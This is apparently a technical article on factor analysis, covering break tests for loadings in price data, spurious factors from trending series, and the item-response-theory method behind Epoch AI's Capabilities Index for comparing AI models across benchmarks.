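Breitung and Eickmeier adapt the Chow test, a standard comparison of regression coefficients before and after a given date. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates the factors by PCA, regresses a price series on them and keeps the residuals. A second regression then tries to explain those residuals with the factors and with a copy of the factors that is set to zero before the suspected break. If the loadings did not change, this second regression should explain almost nothing. The test statistic is

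$$s_i = T R_i^2$$

where $T$ is the number of months and $R_i^2$ is the share of the residual variance that the second regression explains. Without a break, $s_i$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, one for each factor. With nine factors and 528 months, the test rejects constant loadings at the 5% level if $R_i^2$ exceeds about 3.2%.

To test all $N$ series together, Breitung and Eickmeier add up the statistics and check whether the sum is too large:

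$$LM^* = \frac{\sum_i s_i - rN}{\sqrt{2rN}}$$

If there is no break, the sum of the test statistics for 132 series and nine factors should be about 1,188, with a standard deviation of 49. This combined test assumes that the idiosyncratic components are independent, which is rarely exactly true of prices.

An analyst who chooses the number of factors, $r$, from the whole sample will tend to include the extra factors that the break created. These factors absorb the change in loadings, so the test may miss it. Breitung and Eickmeier therefore recommend choosing $r$ separately for the periods before and after the break.

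They applied a version of the test that also allows for autocorrelation to 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2003. The suspected break date was January 1984, the usual starting point of the "Great Moderation", when output growth and inflation became much less volatile. The loadings of 55% of the series changed, including those of consumer price inflation, the Federal Reserve's policy rate and inventories. A common criterion for the number of factors indicated four before 1984, six afterwards and seven over the whole period. Seven is less than the sum of four and six, as one would expect if many loadings stayed the same.

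The test found breaks in 18% of 209 euro-area series around the signing of the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and in 40% at the creation of the European Central Bank in 1999. The same criterion chose three, four and five factors for the three successive periods, but nine for the whole sample.

These percentages are rough. An alternative test put the Maastricht figure at 63% instead of 18%, though in simulations it rejected constant loadings far too often. The US test also rejected constant loadings at almost every date Breitung and Eickmeier tried. January 1984 fit best, but the loadings probably changed at other times too. The journal version, Breitung and Eickmeier (2011), extends the test to breaks at an unknown date. In *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models*, Han and Inoue (2011) test the joint hypothesis that every loading is constant.

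### How much instability PCA tolerates

Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012) show in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* that factor estimates that ignore a break in the loadings are often still good, even if more than half of the loadings in a standard data set changed in 1984. They write each loading as its starting value plus a deviation, so the deviation multiplied by the factor becomes one more error term. If these errors are largely independent across series, they shrink when PCA averages over many series.

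Suppose 100 series start with loadings of 1, and each loading then moves up or down by 0.3 at random. The average loading changes by about 0.03. If all 100 loadings instead move up by 0.3, the average also moves up by 0.3, and adding more series would not reduce that change.

The theory therefore places a tighter limit on a single large break that affects many series in the same way. Bates and colleagues show that PCA keeps its usual accuracy if the number of affected series grows no faster than the square root of the total. If a panel of 100 series can tolerate a break in 10 of them, a panel of 400 can tolerate a break in 20, so the share falls from 10% to 5%.

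They also ran simulations with instability comparable to what US data show around 1984. In one design, the loadings of 35 of the 100 series changed halfway through the sample. The estimated factors stayed close to those from stable data as long as the panel had at least 100 periods and at least as many series as periods. The instability did more harm to estimates of the number of factors. This fits Breitung and Eickmeier's result, because a break adds factors without necessarily making the estimates of the original ones worse.

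This reassuring result does not apply to the Canadian case, because the pandemic raised the loadings of many goods at once and the changes did not average out. CPI-common also keeps only one factor, whereas the simulations used five and measured how well PCA recovered all of them together. An index built from one component can change substantially even when the factors as a group are well estimated.

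### Two regimes in US inflation

Luciani's 2020 finding that the common component explains only 5.7% of the monthly variance of an average US price is based on data that begin in 1995. In 2024 Hie Joo Ahn and Luciani published a revised version of the paper, using 142 series from 1959 to 2023. They found that common shocks were the main driver of US inflation until the mid-1990s and again after the Covid pandemic, and that idiosyncratic shocks dominated only in between. The effects of common shocks also lasted much longer in the first and last periods. The 2020 result still describes the years it covered, but those years were not typical of the longer period.

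Between the mid-1990s and the pandemic, the prices of nearly all core goods moved almost independently of other prices, and the remaining common movement came mainly from housing. After the pandemic, goods prices began to move with other prices again, while education and health care prices moved more independently. The Canadian loadings changed in much the same way, which suggests that the Bank's method did not cause the instability there.

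Ahn and Luciani argue that a central bank should respond promptly and decisively when common shocks dominate and have lasting effects, and that it can otherwise focus on stabilising the real economy. A bank that relied on loadings estimated on data from 1995 to 2019 would have attributed much of the initial rise in goods prices in 2021 to particular sectors.

To detect a change of regime, Ahn and Luciani divide the variance of the first principal component by that of the second. A high ratio means that one common movement stands out from the rest. They calculate this ratio over a moving window of past years, standardise it to $\tilde z_t$, and turn it into a probability that common, long-lasting shocks dominate:

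$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma \tilde z_t}}$$

The paper sets $\gamma$ to 5, so a ratio half a standard deviation above its mean gives a probability of 92%. With $\gamma = 1$, the same ratio would give 62%. The percentages therefore depend partly on the choice of $\gamma$, although the direction of change does not.

A five-year window reacts faster than a fifteen-year one but gives more false alarms. Ahn and Luciani report that the model showed evidence of the new regime by August 2021, only a few months after inflation began rising sharply. This is encouraging, but they designed the method already knowing what had happened in 2021 and 2022.

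### When more series make the estimate worse

Averaging more series normally brings an estimate closer to the common factor. But Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, found that adding series can make the resulting factors less useful for forecasting. This tends to happen when idiosyncratic errors are correlated across series.

Suppose ten prices each equal the common factor plus independent noise, where the factor has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4. The analyst then adds ten fuel prices that also contain the common factor, but their noise is identical because it all comes from the price of crude oil. PCA gives each fuel price almost four times the weight of each of the original ten.

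| Data and method | Correlation with the true factor | First component's variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate prices, PCA | 0.85 | 28% |
| Ten separate and ten fuel prices, plain average | 0.69 | – |
| Ten separate and ten fuel prices, PCA | 0.53 | 53% |
| Ten separate prices and one merged fuel price, PCA | 0.86 | 27% |

Doubling the number of series makes the estimate much worse, and PCA does worse than a plain average because it gives the most weight to series that move together, whatever the reason. The component's share of the variance also nearly doubles, so a high share is not evidence that the component measures the intended factor. Standardising the data would change nothing here because all the series already have the same variance.

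Merging the fuel prices solves the problem, which is why Luciani combined price indexes that came from the same source. Deciding what to merge is harder when series are similar but not copies.

A factor that dominates a small data set can also be minor in a larger one, where other groups of series outnumber the ones it drives. If that factor is the one useful for forecasting, the larger set gives worse forecasts. Boivin and Ng found that forecasts using factors from as few as 40 pre-screened series were often as good as those using factors from all 147, or better. Weighting series according to their properties also improved the forecasts. Forecasters can use later data to check which selection worked, but an analyst who wants to measure an unobserved quantity must justify the selection in some other way.

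### Trends that imitate factors

PCA can find large common components in unrelated series. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, prove this for nonstationary data. The simplest example is a set of independent random walks. Each series is the running total of its own random shocks, so the series share no factor, yet a few principal components explain nearly all of the variation.

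This happens because random walks move slowly. Over any fixed period, a typical one ends up well above or well below where it started. PCA fits the sign and size of every loading, so a single smooth curve from high to low fits many of the series reasonably well, with positive loadings for those that fell and negative for those that rose. A second curve that falls and then recovers explains much of the remaining variation.

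After subtracting each series' mean, the best-fitting curves for long random walks are cosine waves, and Onatski and Wang note that plots of spurious factors do look like them. The $k$-th curve contains $k$ half-waves and captures variance in proportion to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, its share of the total is

$$\frac{1/k^2}{\pi^2/6} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first three components therefore explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, or 83% in total. Standardising shrinks the series that wandered furthest, mostly those with one long rise or fall, and so reduces the first component's share. For long random walks, the first three shares become roughly 44%, 18% and 9%.

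More series would not help, because PCA approaches these shares as the panel grows. The usual diagnostics also fail. Onatski and Wang show that standard criteria for the number of factors count the spurious ones as real. Tests on the remaining "idiosyncratic" parts often suggest that they are stationary, as if the factors had accounted for the trends.

Spurious components can appear even when only some of the series are random walks. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) simulated data with no common factor, in which half of the series were random walks and half were pure noise. Three components still appeared to explain 38% of the variance. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) finds similar behaviour in series that return to their mean, but only very slowly.

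### Why economists use price changes

Price levels resemble random walks with an upward drift. The drift makes them correlate, and PCA on them would be unreliable even without it. Taking month-to-month changes removes both problems, because the change in a random walk is the latest shock, and the shocks to independent series are uncorrelated. For 100 such series over 400 months, the first component's share of the variance falls to about 2%, and what remains comes from chance correlations in a finite sample.

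Inflation rates can themselves be persistent, so differencing prices once may not be enough. Ahn and Luciani found that the first component's share of the variance of US inflation rates fell sharply between the early and later decades, but fell far less when they used changes in the inflation rates. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of common movement was a loss of persistence. This supports their view that the regime changed, but it also means that the large first component of the earlier decades partly reflects how slowly inflation moved at the time.

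The period over which analysts measure price changes also matters. Consecutive twelve-month changes share eleven of their twelve months, so they have a correlation of 0.92 even if monthly changes are independent. Hamilton and colleagues forecast each series from its own past and apply PCA to the forecast errors, so they don't have to decide by hand which series to difference. The choice of forecast horizon raises a similar problem, because errors over longer horizons are smoother and so more likely to produce spurious factors. They find that two-year errors work well with 50 years of data, and recommend one-year or one-month errors for shorter samples.

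Long horizons also make extreme errors less likely. In one example, the chance of an error larger than four standard deviations is 1.4% for one-month errors and 0.005% for two-year errors. This helps with episodes such as spring 2020, when a few extreme months could otherwise dominate the estimate.

CPI-common uses twelve-month changes, so its common factor could plausibly be spurious, but the loadings are some evidence against this. A spurious factor from driftless series would have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative loadings, whereas Khan and colleagues found that 41 of 54 prices moved in the same direction as the common component. The component's link with the output gap, which was not used to estimate it, is also evidence against a purely spurious result.

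Diebold (2020), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, suggests that real shared trends probably differ from spurious ones in being cointegrated, meaning that the series wander but some combination of them does not, as with the prices of one share on two exchanges. Differencing such data has the drawback of giving less weight to the slow movements that the series share, and common inflation in Luciani's data was most visible in those movements.

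Onatski and Wang advise researchers always to compare results from levels with results from changes. Raviv, in *Beware of Spurious Factors*, describes a less formal check from their paper, plotting the estimated factor beside one estimated from pure random walks. If the two factors look closely alike, or if levels and changes give different results, the factor needs further investigation, but neither result proves that it is spurious.

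Economists can calculate these changes because statistical offices price the same items every month. A table of AI models has no direct equivalent, since each row is a different model and release dates are irregular. Newer models tend to score higher on most benchmarks, so even if mathematics and coding had improved for unrelated reasons, the two scores would correlate strongly across models released over several years. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would remove most of that shared trend, but it would leave fewer models and a narrower range of ability from which to estimate a factor.

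## Placing models and benchmarks on one capability scale

Few AI models are tested on the same benchmarks, so a table of scores by model and benchmark is mostly empty. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table's 6,802 cells. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on their method for handling such a table.

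Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then all score close to the maximum, so the scores no longer show which is better. Evaluators move on to harder benchmarks and rarely run older models on them, because those models would fail almost completely. A model from 2023 and a model from 2025 may therefore have no benchmark in common.

Simpler methods fail when models are tested on different benchmarks. Averaging each model's scores would favor models tested on easier benchmarks. For example, Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, whereas GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of far harder math problems. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, but many pairs have too few models in common to calculate it.

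Evaluators also obtained the scores in different ways. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and took the rest from outside sources, whose prompts and tools differ. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This favours models with more attempts, because the better of two equally noisy scores is on average about half a standard deviation too high.

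### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues adapt item response theory, which lets educational testers compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point and reflects how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so scores climb steeply from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallower curve.

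Rearranging the equation shows how close it is to the one-factor equation for prices:

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Capability is the factor, the slope is the loading, and the last term is a constant for each benchmark. The model is now linear in the log-odds instead of the score, so no prediction can exceed 100%.

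Real benchmarks do not fit this curve exactly. Ho and colleagues note that guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

### How shared models link benchmarks

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. Its log-odds are about +2 and −2, so its capability is two units above the easier benchmark's difficulty and two units below the harder one's, which puts the difficulties four units apart. A second model takes only the easier benchmark, a third takes only the harder one, and both score 50%. Each model's capability then equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took, so the third is four units more capable than the second, even though they have no test in common.

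In practice the slopes are unknown too. Linking a new benchmark to an established one takes at least two shared models of different capability, because each model gives one equation and there are two unknowns. Averaging out the noise takes more models.

Links can also run through intermediate benchmarks. The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published in 2025 and the index values it estimated at the time. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of an American mathematics competition.

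| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 135 | – | 31% | 2% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4o mini connects GSM8K to the competition problems, and the three models below it connect those problems to FrontierMath. This chain places Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 on the same scale.

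The first link is weak, however. Only five models in these data were tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second. Both curves are fairly flat in those ranges, so a small error in the score means a large error in estimated capability. The full index does not depend on this link, because at the time it included 39 benchmarks and many other models that connected them. Epoch AI added a set of older benchmarks because a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise, according to its *FAQ*.

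Early models have the fewest links. Ho and colleagues mainly use data from 2023 onwards. When they included earlier results, they estimated GPT-4 to be 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 to be one unit above GPT-4, although many users had found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. One explanation they offer is that there is too little data on early models to estimate their capabilities reliably.

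### Fixing the zero point and the unit

As in the one-factor equation, the data cannot determine the size of a unit, so the analyst has to choose it. The analyst also has to choose the zero point, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences $C_m - D_b$ unchanged.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale corresponds to about 24 points on the index.

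Only differences on this scale are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. This is true in one sense, because on any given benchmark each ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor.

That equality comes from the choice of an S-shaped curve, and the data give little reason to prefer that curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which equal steps in capability add equal numbers of percentage points. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variance in scores, and the S-shaped curve accounted for 86.4%. In cross-validation, the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The order of the models is therefore better supported than the sizes of the gaps between them.

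### The least-squares fit

The paper finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula, because Epoch AI still uses this method to estimate capabilities within single fields such as mathematics. The computer minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\text{predicted}_n - \text{observed}_n)^2 + \frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\left(\sum_b(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2) + \sum_m C_m^2\right)$$

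where $N$ is the number of scores, $M$ the number of models and $B$ the number of benchmarks. Empty cells simply do not appear in the first sum. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks there are 253 quantities to estimate after fixing the zero point and the unit, so each one has about five scores behind it on average. The second term is a small penalty on large values. It has little effect where scores are plentiful, but it keeps an estimate from running off to an extreme value when the scores barely constrain it.

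### Combining two scores

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
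| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Consider a model that scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Solving the equation for capability gives

$$C = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

which is 139.8 for the first score and 149.9 for the second. Going by WeirdML, the model is close to 140, and going by ARC-AGI it is close to 150.

The two scores don't deserve equal weight. Around the midpoint, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5.25 on ARC-AGI. If both scores have a typical error of 10 percentage points, WeirdML measures capability to within about 5 ECI points and ARC-AGI to within about 1.9. Weights should be inversely proportional to the squared errors, so ARC-AGI gets $(0.21/0.08)^2 \approx 6.9$ times the weight of WeirdML:

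$$\hat C \approx \frac{139.8 + 6.9 \times 149.9}{7.9} \approx 148.6$$

Minimising the squared errors directly gives 148.4, because the curves flatten slightly away from the midpoint. A plain average of the two capabilities would be 144.9.

At a capability of 148.6, the model's expected scores are 56% on WeirdML and 66% on ARC-AGI, which leaves residuals of −17 and +6 percentage points. The model may have been unlucky on WeirdML, or it may really be better at puzzles than at machine learning. The fit counts the residuals as error in either case, because it gives each model only one capability value.

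A steep benchmark measures capability precisely only over a narrow range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI score of 174 in November 2026. The published parameters imply that a model at 174 should score 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. One more ECI point would add about 0.7 percentage points to the WeirdML score but only 0.05 to the ARC-AGI score, so WeirdML, the shallower benchmark, is more informative at the current frontier.

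### The Bayesian index

The weights in this example assume that the two benchmarks are equally noisy. If ARC-AGI scores had 2.6 times the error of WeirdML scores, the weights would be equal and the estimate would fall to 144.9. The paper's least-squares fit assumes equal noise everywhere, but the current index does not. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presented the current version in November.

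| | Least-squares fit in the paper | Bayesian index in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same for every score | A separate level for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Models included | Those with scores on at least four benchmarks | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Result | One best value per model | A range of plausible values per model |
| Error bars | The change that would increase the loss by 5% | The 5th to the 95th percentile of the plausible values |

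The equation for the expected score stays the same. Around it, the new version assumes that actual scores follow a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ the noise level of the benchmark, the standard deviation is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when it is 50%, by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 points when it is 99%. This is more realistic than constant noise, since the score of a model that can solve nearly every task has little room to vary. A 5-point difference is therefore weighted much more heavily when the expected score is near 100% than when it is near 50%.

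Scores of exactly 0% or 100% cause a problem because the beta distribution uses the logarithm of a score's distance from each end, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Epoch AI therefore replaces these scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. On a benchmark of 50 questions, one wrong answer gives a score of 98%, or log-odds of 3.9. A perfect score, adjusted to 99.9%, has log-odds of 6.9. Getting that one question right therefore raises the log-odds about as much as improving from 50% to 95%. If Epoch AI had chosen 99% as the upper limit, a perfect score would have log-odds of only 4.6. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice.

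The inclusion rule now counts only scores in the range where benchmarks separate models well. A model with ten scores, seven of them above 90%, would have qualified for the paper's data but no longer does, because only three of its scores count. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

A Bayesian fit starts from assumptions about which values are plausible, called priors, and updates them with the data. Epoch AI gives capabilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, so the scores alone determine them. The priors contain no information about release date, developer or computing power. The slopes share one prior distribution and the noise levels share another, and the fit estimates the spread of each from the data. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores clearly indicate otherwise.

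The standard run then draws 4,000 sets of parameters, each of which plausibly explains all the scores together. A model's ECI is the average of its capability estimates across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of them. The error bars in the paper could not be interpreted as probabilities in this way. Before the switch, Epoch AI's index used bootstrap intervals, made by refitting the statistical model to random resamples of the scores.

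Complete sets of parameters also make it easier to compare two models. The models' capability intervals may overlap even though one model is almost certainly better, because an error in the difficulty of a benchmark they both took shifts both estimates in the same direction. Counting the sets in which one model has the higher capability accounts for this shared error. If model A is higher in 3,600 of the 4,000 sets, the probability that it is more capable than model B is 90%, given the assumptions of the fit.

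Every set is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models therefore have no interval. The other models' intervals describe their position relative to the pair, so they include the uncertainty about the distance between the two anchors. If the fit underestimates that distance by 5%, a model that belongs at 174 appears at about 176, while one at 140 moves by only half a point.

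New data can also change old values, as happened with the Bank of Canada's CPI-common. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new scores can change the ECI of a model whose own scores have not changed. A change of method can also change a model's ECI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee used the earlier method to put GPT-6 Astra at 166. The gap between that figure and Claude Fable 5.2's 174 therefore reflects the difference in methods as well as any difference between the models.

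### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each benchmark's scores the fitted curve accounts for ($R^2$). The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Epoch AI separately found that single benchmarks' correlations with the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90.

These figures look good partly because each benchmark's scores help determine the capability estimates that are then used to predict those scores. The general rise in scores over time also inflates these figures.

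Some of the prediction errors depend on the developer. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different abilities, which a single capability score cannot represent. Predictions for small models can also be far off. In the 2025 data, Falcon-7B had a higher ECI than Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B (95 compared with 85) but a much lower score on GSM8K (7% compared with 35%).

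A measure that was not used in the fit gives a more independent check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task, measured by the time a human would need, the model can complete with a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of the time horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that have both figures. When they tested the line on the remaining models, the $R^2$ was 0.85.

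Single benchmarks mostly predicted time horizons less well. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative $R^2$, so guessing the average time horizon would have worked better. This is surprising because METR's tasks also involve software, and it suggests that results for single benchmarks are unstable.

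On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gave a similar rule of thumb, 5 points, when it launched the index. The match supports the claim that the index measures something beyond its own benchmarks. But the index and time horizons have both risen steadily, so part of the agreement may come from that shared trend.

### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

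Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead use one overall score per benchmark, because many developers and leaderboards publish nothing more detailed. This lets them include many more benchmarks, with a wider range of difficulties, than earlier applications of item response theory to language models. The drawback is that the least-squares fit counts a score on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, as one observation, the same as a score on a benchmark with a few dozen.

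An arbitrary choice about how to divide questions into benchmarks can therefore change the result. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit without adding any data. In the two-benchmark example, splitting ARC-AGI would raise the estimate from 148.6 to 149.2, and splitting WeirdML would lower it to 147.6. The effect of a single split is small, but having many overlapping benchmarks in a field is much like splitting one benchmark many times. A price index avoids this problem by weighting goods by how much people spend on them, but benchmarks have no such weights.

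The separate noise levels in the Bayesian index should solve part of the problem. Each half contains fewer questions, so its scores scatter more and the fit gives it less weight. This works for errors that come from the choice of questions, but not when a model is unusually good at that kind of puzzle. That strength raises the scores on both halves, and the fit treats them as two independent signs of high capability.

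Ho and colleagues suggest collecting results for individual questions across many benchmarks and fitting the model to those. They also point out that an analyst can already give more weight to the benchmarks most relevant to a given purpose. This weighting would be deliberate rather than accidental, but somebody would have to justify it.

### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

New benchmarks are often so hard that almost all scores lie near zero, on the flat part of the curve. Such scores are enough to establish that a benchmark is difficult, but not to estimate its difficulty precisely. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The implied difficulty is 169 if the benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, and 199 if it has the same slope as WeirdML. Choosing between these estimates requires scores from the middle of the curve, and no model scores that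 high yet.

The fit still assigns a difficulty to each of the newest benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues report much wider error bars for these estimates and think their method somewhat overestimates them. An estimate that a benchmark lies 30 points beyond the best model is therefore a poor guide to how long models will take to saturate it. Once stronger models start to score in the middle range, the slope becomes measurable and the estimated difficulty can fall sharply. The next joint fit then also revises the capability estimates for models that took the benchmark earlier.

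## How many abilities lie behind the scores

Giving each model a single capability value makes sense only if scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI checked this for 15 benchmarks by comparing how each pair ranks the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on another when the two are of different kinds.

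These correlations are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. They also depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

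### Telling components from chance

PCA produces components until they account for all the variance, so the analyst must decide how many to treat as meaningful. The first component is larger than the rest even in random numbers, because some columns in any finite table correlate by chance and PCA weights the columns to capture as much of that shared variation as possible.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, measures how large such chance components get.

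1. Calculate the variance of each component in the real table.
2. Fill many tables of the same size with independent random numbers and calculate the variance of their components too.
3. Compare the largest real component with the largest random one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Stop at the first real component that is no larger than its random counterpart, and keep those before it.

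Analysts differ on how far a component must exceed the random ones. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a strict threshold, requiring each component to exceed the 95th percentile of its counterparts in 500 random tables.

The size of the table matters a great deal. The figures below are approximate averages for random data with standardised columns.

| Models | Tests | Variance of the largest random component | Share of all variance |
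|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 591 | 12 | 1.3 | 11% |
| 4,395 | 19 | 1.1 | 6% |

A real ability that affects only two or three tests would be hard to distinguish from chance with 29 models, though even a minor component can be statistically significant when there are thousands.

Passing means only that the columns are not independent. A shared upward trend or a judge model that gives higher scores to one developer's style can also create a component that passes.

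### Why estimates run from two fifths to three quarters

Several analyses report how much of the variation in scores one factor explains. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looks for a counterpart to the general factor in human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses ten widely used benchmarks before introducing new tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the data behind the ECI. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measures how much benchmarks duplicate one another. Its two results in the table come from the same public leaderboard.

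| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general and one narrower factor | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | PCA after filling in missing scores | About half |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | PCA | 76% |
| Sha and Zhao | 188 | 43 subtasks | PCA | 41% |

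The choice of method alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the 66% and the 75%, so the difference does not show that AI abilities became more unified. In a factor model with standardised scores, a factor's share of the variance is the average of its squared loadings. Haznitrama and colleagues' loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, so the factor explains 59% of the variance in the first test and 89% in the second. Ilić and Gignac's model includes a narrower factor, which accounts for some of the variance that several tests share. Their 12 tests have an average correlation of 0.73, so the first component from PCA on the same table would explain at least $0.73 + 0.27/12$, or about 75%, of the variance.

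Adding up questions before the analysis has an even larger effect. Take 100 questions that all correlate with one another at 0.3. PCA on the single questions gives the first component 31% of the variance. If the analyst first groups the questions into ten tests of ten, the luck in individual questions partly averages out. The correlation between two tests is then

$$\frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} = 0.81$$

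and the first component's share is 83%. The models, the questions and the ability behind them are the same in both cases.

Sha and Zhao found such a difference in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. They describe a table by its effective number of dimensions,

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

where $s_k$ is the variance share of component $k$. If $K$ components have equal shares, ED equals $K$. For the 14 subject scores of MMLU-Pro it is 1.1, which means that the first component holds about 95% of the variance. For the 12,257 single questions it is 6.8, and the first component holds 36%. Coarser scores don't always look more uniform, though. In a test of how well models call software functions, the second component takes 26% of the variance of the category scores but only 5% for single questions.

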